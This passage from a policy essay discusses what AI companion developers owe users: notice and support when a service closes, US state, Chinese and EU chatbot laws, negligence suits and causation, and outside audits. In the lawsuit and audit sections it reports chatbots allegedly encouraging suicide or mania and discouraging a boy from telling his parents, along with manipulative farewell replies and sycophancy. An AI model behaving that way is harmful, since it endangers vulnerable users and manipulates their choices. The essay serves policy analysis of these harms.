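| Old version | Keeps it available to existing users while it is safe and affordable | Indirect evidence: users asked for it, and Luka and OpenAI both brought old versions back |
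| Support | Offers crisis contacts and trained staff before the change and for some months after it | Indirect evidence of need, since some posts about loss mentioned suicide; little on which kind of support works |
| Reserve | Sets aside money to pay for the other steps | Argument alone |

Sixty days' notice would leave time for an export that takes four weeks, and for people to find other companionship. It would also give them longer to dread the ending, as participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial seem to have done in its last week. A developer can reduce this dread by announcing the date clearly and letting users choose whether to get reminders.

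The company should make the announcement itself, because a character that talked about its own approaching death could make users feel guilty. Users should still be able to say goodbye to the companion, as many participants in the same trial chose to do, although nobody has shown that a farewell reduces grief.

Support should reach people who never ask for it. The developer could write to everyone who has used the companion heavily in recent months, without assuming they are all in distress. If the developer already has evidence that someone is in danger, it should arrange for trained staff to contact them before it shuts the companion down. Help should also remain available after the closure, when users can no longer find it in the app.

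A developer that is replacing a model could test whether a longer transition helps users. It could give everyone the same notice and crisis support but choose at random who gets an extra month with both versions. It could then ask both groups about grief, loneliness and contact with other people after one, six and twelve months. This would track grief for far longer than the analyses of Reddit posts did.

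All these steps cost money, which companies often lack when they close. At Character.AI's recent rate of loss, staying open for another 60 days would cost roughly $16 million to $18 million. A developer can save for this while it still has an income. If serving each user costs $3 a month, keeping the service open for two more months costs $6 per user, and setting aside 25 cents per user each month would cover that in two years. Exports and support staff would cost extra. The developer should put the money in a trust for users, because creditors may take money held in its ordinary accounts if it goes bankrupt. It should also require any buyer to honour its privacy promises and closure plan, since the buyer may one day have to close the service too.

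## Holding developers to their obligations

California's and New York's laws on AI companions don't require developers to set aside money for closing a service, so for now that duty depends on goodwill. For other duties, legislatures can set penalties, courts can make companies pay for harm they caused, and outsiders can hold companies to their published promises. A regulator enforcing a statute usually needs to show only that a company broke a rule, but a bereaved family suing the company must show that its conduct led to the death.

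### State laws

New York acted first, in May 2025. Its law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), protects adults as well as children. It covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. During long conversations, these systems must remind users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, although there is little evidence that such reminders help. The law exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the developer of an assistant like Colin's could argue that the law doesn't apply.

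The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed in October, makes that argument harder because it defines a companion chatbot as any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. It exempts a few systems, such as customer service bots. Both laws put the duties on whoever offers the chatbot to users, so a firm that only supplies the underlying model may not have any.

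In September 2026, California added Adam's Law (SB 1119), named after Adam Raine, which protects users under 18. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires developers to assess the risks to children before they release or substantially change a companion chatbot. Unless a parent changes the settings, memory and push notifications stay off, and a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Developers must also take reasonable measures to stop the system from claiming to have emotions, simulating romance, flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.

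Most of these rules start in July 2027. The same act deletes SB 243's protections for known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, and does not delay the deletion until July. California bills normally take effect in January, so the act appears to leave children without the old reminders or the new limits for six months. SB 243's rules on suicidal users stay in force throughout.

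New York's second law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, applies to nearly any chatbot that holds a conversation. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that developers may not offer to minors, including flattery, personal opinions and outputs suggesting that the system has human emotions. A developer can offer these features to adults only after checking their age.

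Some of the twelve could prevent good replies. If a 15-year-old wrote that her mother had died and the chatbot asked what her mother was like, that might count as a banned question about emotions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy (2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*) that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. Another rule bars the system from using anything about a child's health or personal life from an earlier session. Read literally, it would stop ChatGPT from using a "safety summary" to recognise that a girl who seems calm today wrote about suicide yesterday. California avoided this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory.

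About a dozen states had passed companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon's law lets users sue for $1,000 per violation, while a narrower Tennessee law bars AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's law also regulates design that keeps users engaged, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. It lets courts award up to three times a person's actual losses, with a cap of $25,000, according to Mondaq.

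| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 (in force) | All users of systems designed to simulate a relationship | Refer suicidal users to crisis services; remind users that it isn't human | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 (in force) | All users of systems capable of meeting social needs | Publish and follow a suicide protocol; disclose AI where people could be misled; report crisis referrals from July 2027 | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
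| Oregon SB 1546 (January 2027) | Users of companion chatbots, with more duties towards minors | Disclose AI; interrupt suicidal conversations with a referral; file annual reports | $1,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225 (January 2027) | Users of companion chatbots, with more duties towards minors | Disclose AI; follow a self-harm protocol; meet rules on engagement | Damages, which a court can increase |
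| New York, 2026 (January 2027) | Under-18s using almost any chatbot | Avoid twelve features; check ages | Up to $25,000 per violation; a court can order data and algorithms destroyed |
| California SB 1119 (mostly July 2027) | Under-18s using companion chatbots | Assess risks; limit use by default; undergo audits | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional; families can sue for actual harm |

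### Congress, China and the European Union

Federal law could replace much of this. In June 2026, the House passed a package of child safety bills (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026)). Several senators called it "toothless" as a Senate committee advanced its own proposals (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). One Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, responds partly to children's emotional dependence on chatbots (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). A separate draft, reported in September, would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). In late October, Levy wrote that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI. The Justice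 Department may also challenge state laws in court, since the president ordered it in December 2025 to set up a task force to do so (Nelson Mullins).

China has a national rule that covers adults. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that five agencies issued it in April 2026 and that it took effect on 15 July. The December 2025 draft aimed to prevent addiction and other psychological harm from systems that engage people emotionally, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found it unclear whether the draft covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The draft required developers to watch for dependence, remind users to pause after two hours and notify them before withdrawing a feature. Penalties ranged from a warning to suspension of the service. The duty to watch for dependence would cover gradual harm that the American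 suicide protocols miss, but developers would have to monitor private conversations closely to fulfil it.

The EU's AI Act has no special category for companions. Since August 2026, it has required developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. Fines for breaking this rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions in a way reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability with similar effects. Fines for these can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. A companion that talks a suicidal user out of getting help could plausibly break the ban, but one that delays someone's departure by 98 seconds probably doesn't, because nobody has shown that the delay causes significant harm.

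### Negligence and defective products

Someone who has already been hurt usually relies on older law. A negligence claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused an injury. Product liability focuses on the product instead, and in many US states a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits and a reasonable alternative would have been safer. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. An AI companion that discourages a suicidal boy from telling his parents is a strong candidate for a defective design, because its developer could remove that behaviour without losing anything useful.

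Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. According to Senator Padilla's office, she claimed that the company had used addictive design and that a chatbot encouraged him to "come home" seconds before he died. She also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its chats. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts. No jury tested the evidence, because Character.AI and Google settled several cases, including Garcia's, in January 2026 (AlgeriaTech (2026)).

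In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his death, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides can cite the same conversations. If a system repeatedly recommends a helpline but also gives dangerous replies, the recommendations show that it could detect the danger, which may make it harder to excuse the developer's failure to prevent the dangerous replies.

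More families and users have since sued. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026), a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his mania before he attempted suicide. The legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight states also sued OpenAI that month under consumer protection law. There is still no reported verdict on whether a chatbot caused a user's death.

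### Proving causation when the science is unsettled

Courts divide causation into two questions: whether a product can cause a certain kind of harm at all, and whether it caused this person's harm. Statistics bear on both. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, and a companion with ten million users raises their risk by half. Then 1,500 users die instead of 1,000. If RR is the relative risk, meaning the rate among users divided by the rate they would otherwise have had, the chance that the companion made the difference in any one death is

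(RR − 1) ÷ RR

If an AI companion raises the number of deaths among its users from 1,000 to 1,500, the chance that it caused any one of them is 500 ÷ 1,500, or about 33%. A civil court asks whether the product more likely than not caused the harm, so on these figures alone all 1,500 families would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 500 additional deaths. If the companion tripled the risk, the chance would be 67% and all 3,000 families would win, including 1,000 whose relatives would have died anyway. The result changes when the risk doubles, and in 1995 a US appeals court required evidence of at least a doubling in a case about a drug for morning sickness.

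Nobody has measured the relative risk for chatbots and suicide, and no randomized trial is likely to be large enough to do so. Claimants therefore rely on chat transcripts, which are unusually good evidence of what happened. A jury may find that a particular reply mattered to the person who received it, even if the product's average effect is small. But like Sophie Rottenberg's, the transcripts don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation unless an exception applies, such as when the defendant had a special responsibility for the person.

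Alternatively, the company could pay each family in proportion to the probability that it caused the death. If each of the 1,500 families received a third of full damages, the company would pay for 500 deaths, the number it caused. This would be fairer than all-or-nothing damages, but it requires a probability that researchers don't know.

The EU has instead made cases easier to prove. Its new product liability directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. If scientific or technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product caused the harm once the claimant shows that this is likely. The company, which has the logs, then bears the burden of rebutting that presumption.

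Statutory penalties mostly avoid these difficulties. New York can fine a developer that has no suicide protocol even if nobody has died. But a fine doesn't compensate anyone, and a developer can follow every rule while its product harms people in ways legislators didn't foresee. Lawsuits can address such harm, though usually only after it has happened.

### What companies promise

Companies' own rules go further than the law in some respects. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2025, the company added a passage on respecting users' ties to other people and not encouraging emotional reliance. A year later it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency, and dropped much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI can rewrite these rules without asking anyone. Anthropic published a constitution for its model,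 Claude, in January 2026. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and should care that people who rely on it for comfort have other support.

The companies do most of the checking themselves. OpenAI chose the conversations and wrote the grading guide for its test of emotional reliance, and the clinicians who graded some replies were working for OpenAI. Outsiders can test the finished product, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did when it found that parental alerts failed. But they can't see the training targets or follow users over time, and a company can ignore what they find.

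A company may also be unable to keep its promises if it runs out of money. In October 2025, Character.AI said it would set up and fund an independent safety laboratory, but a year later the company was bankrupt.

A published promise can still gain legal force indirectly. Consumer law in the United States prohibits deceptive business practices, so a regulator can sue a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't provide. But this also gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises like "We take well-being seriously", which are almost impossible to break, over promises that are easy to check, like 60 days' notice.

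In the table, "required" means that a law in California, New York or the EU requires the step, and "promised" means that at least one major developer has publicly committed to it.

| Duty | Adults | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the system is an AI | Required, with exceptions | Required |
| Refer suicidal users to help | Required | Required |
| Say that long-term effects are unknown | Neither | Neither, though California requires a notice that companions may not suit some minors |
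| Avoid claims of feeling and simulated romance | Neither | Required from 2027 |
| Avoid flattery | Promised | Required from 2027 |
| Keep engagement from shaping the system at users' expense | Promised | Partly required from 2027 |
| Look for harm that develops slowly | Promised in part, through tests of replies | Partly required, through California's risk assessments |
| Avoid inviting expectations the company won't meet | Neither, beyond ordinary rules on deception | Neither, beyond the rules above |
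| Give notice of important changes, with reasons | Neither as a general rule | Neither as a general rule |
| Avoid reshaping the system around the company's own idea of users' good | Neither | Neither |
| Help people when a service ends | Promised case by case, as with Character.AI's exports | Promised case by case |

Legislators have concentrated on children and emergencies, where the public can see the harm and few people object to intervention. Adults have hardly any legal protection against the slower effects of attachment. Yet some of the duties missing from the law, such as announcing important changes to a system, are among the easiest to justify, because they don't depend on evidence of harm.

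### Should there be a legal duty of care?

Legislators could fill these gaps without listing every forbidden feature by imposing a general duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. An earlier draft of SB 1119 contained such a duty, along with punitive damages, but the legislators who wrote the bill removed both before it passed (CalMatters, 2026).

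A general duty applies to whatever developers invent next, so it doesn't go out of date as a list of banned features does. If a company discovered that a new voice led lonely people to stop seeing their friends, it would have to act even if no statute mentioned voices. The duty would also discourage companies from avoiding the search for harm. A regulator could step in before anyone had been badly hurt, whereas a family can sue for damages only afterward. A careful company would no longer lose customers to a rival that ignored the risks, since both would have to meet the same standard.

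Opponents doubt that anyone could know in advance what the duty required. When informed people disagree about whether warmth helps or harms, a developer can't tell which choice a court will later call unreasonable. The company may find it safest to refuse emotional conversations altogether, which would hurt lonely users. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason in 2025 for vetoing the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. He feared that the bill could amount to a total ban for minors.

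Cost is another objection. A $300,000 audit costs $30 per user for a company with 10,000 users, but 1.5 cents per user for one with 20 million. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that nearly 100 state bills could create a patchwork of laws that is hard to comply with and protects children poorly. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

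California exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032. This spares small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of how many people are at risk. Character.AI went bankrupt with about 20 million monthly users. An exemption based on the number of users would still spare a start-up with a few thousand customers, but not a company with many users but little revenue.

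Free speech protections could be the biggest obstacle to regulation in the United States. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the research showed at best a correlation with aggression. A law that stops a chatbot from expressing opinions could fail for the same reason, especially if it applied to adults. Judge Conway's ruling leaves open whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Rules about testing, record-keeping and engagement targets regulate the company's conduct more than what the chatbot says, so they should be easier to defend.

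These objections are strong against a duty to prevent all foreseeable emotional harm, but much weaker against a duty to investigate. Under a duty to investigate, a developer would have to assess risks before release, monitor for harm, correct any dangerous behaviour it found and explain its decisions. It could do all this without knowing how five years of use affects people. Legislators could reserve outright bans for practices that don't benefit users, such as replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and review the rules every two or three years as evidence arrives.

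### Records for an outside auditor

Such a duty works only if someone outside the company can check it. SB 1119 requires large developers whose companion chatbots are open to children to have an independent audit by January 2029 and every two years after that. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, and the developer must keep the supporting documents for as long as the chatbot is in use plus five years. But the audit asks mainly whether a company has suitable policies and follows them, and the public sees only a high-level summary. An auditor who wanted to know whether users were being treated well, adults included, should ask for:

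- the release file for each version, including the harms the company decided to measure, any objections from testers, and the name of whoever approved the launch
- every experiment on farewells, notifications, tone or memory, with the measure the company used to choose the winner
- the signals used in training, how much weight user approval had, and the sycophancy results for each version
- the targets and bonuses of the staff who work on the companion
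- totals showing how use, loneliness and contact with other people change over months, especially among the heaviest users
- error rates for the software that detects users in danger, with an explanation of how the company estimated the cases it missed
- the time that flagged conversations waited for a human reviewer, and what happened next
- complaints, reports of serious harm and the company's response to each
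- a log of who read or used private conversations, and whether anyone used them for advertising or pricing
- the dates on which users learned of major changes, the closure plan, and proof that the money for it exists

The auditor shouldn't rely only on records that the company has selected. She could run test conversations on the live product, or draw her own random sample of real conversations, with names removed, from users who have agreed to share them. If she checked 300 random farewells and found no manipulative replies, she could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the true rate was below about 1%. At the 13.5% rate that De Freitas and colleagues found for Chai, she could expect to find about 40 manipulative replies.
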